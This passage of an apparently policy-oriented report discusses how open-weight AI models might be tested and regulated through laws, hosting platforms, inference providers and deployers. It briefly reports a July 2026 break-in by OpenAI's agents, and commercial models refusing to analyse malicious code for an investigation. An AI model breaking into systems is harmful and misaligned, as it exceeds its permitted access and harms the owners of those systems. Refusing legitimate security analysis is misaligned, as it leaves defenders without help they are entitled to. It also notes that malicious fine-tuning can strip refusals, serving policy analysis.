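| SB 53 and RAISE | Large frontier developers such as OpenAI, Google and Meta | Their smaller open releases, and most Chinese developers |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | None directly | No duty to commission an audit |
| China's Interim Measures | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot, for services in China | Dangerous capabilities, and copies used abroad |

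None of these laws guarantees that a company downloading a leading open-weight model will receive a safety result that someone outside the developer has checked.

### Hosting platforms as a point of control

Most people get open-weight models from a few websites, so a platform such as Hugging Face could require file hashes, the name of the parent model and a link to any safety tests before it publishes a model. For the largest new models, it could also hold the files for several weeks while outsiders test them. These requirements would cover both Chinese and American developers without a new law in either country. However, a developer who objected could use another site, and the delay would serve no purpose once the files were public.

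Platforms could also make usage rules easier to enforce by requiring users to accept them before downloading a model. Chae and colleagues explain that US courts are often sceptical of terms that users only see as a link and never accept. Requiring acceptance strengthens a developer's legal position, but the developer still cannot see what people do with the model on their own computers, and anyone can upload the files again without the terms.

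Companies that run open-weight models for others have more control than download sites, because they can filter requests, suspend customers and replace a faulty version for everyone at once. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that in August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services, were Chinese and open-weight. Safety checks by these companies would therefore protect many ordinary users, but would do little against an attacker who can afford to run the model privately.

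### Cost, research and developers abroad

Mandatory testing could be too expensive for small developers. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, also opposed California's audit laws because they would create separate state rules while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A company that had to satisfy a different auditor in each state could spend more on paperwork than on tests.

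EU law limits how much a regulator can demand. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* that a measure must be suitable for its aim, necessary (no less restrictive measure would work equally well), and balanced (its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit). They point out that regulators lack methods for deciding when an AI evaluation meets these conditions.

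The evidence on open-weight models suggests assessing severe misuse with malicious fine-tuning rather than a refusal test on the original model, because attackers can remove the refusals. Fine-tuning may be unnecessary if a model scores far below existing open-weight models on cheap capability tests. Those tests are not enough for a model close to or above the best open-weight models available, and a tampering test costs little compared with training the model. A small university group would then rarely need more than an afternoon of public benchmarks, while Z.ai or Meta would sometimes need weeks of outside testing. Compute is a convenient first filter, but the estimates above show that it should not be the only one.

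Researchers also worry about losing access to open models. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, because commercial American models had refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Hall also quotes Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, who says that academics studying attacks find it much harder to get special access to closed models than those studying defence. A ban on capable open weights would hurt such work, but a duty to test and document them would do so only if it were so expensive that developers stopped releasing them. The Commission took some account of this concern when it raised the compute level at which it treats a model as general-purpose, partly because the smaller models in its earlier examples were academic or non-profit research projects.

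The hardest objection to answer is that strict rules in one country don't bind developers elsewhere. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable abilities from malicious users once capable models are freely available. He is probably right about the most severe misuse, because a single release anywhere is enough to enable it. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They propose common standards that would let developers release weights more openly only as they demonstrated greater safety, but such standards need the support of the countries where the leading developers are based.

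Deployers are easier to regulate than developers, since a bank or hospital in Europe has to follow European rules wherever its model comes from. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face argues that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the permissions an agent receives and the isolated environments in which it runs. A regulator or large customer could require an outside test of that system, using the exact copy of the model in the product. The test would cover fine-tuning, compression and tools that the developer never saw, and it would not need the developer's cooperation. It would not stop anyone else from misusing the weights.
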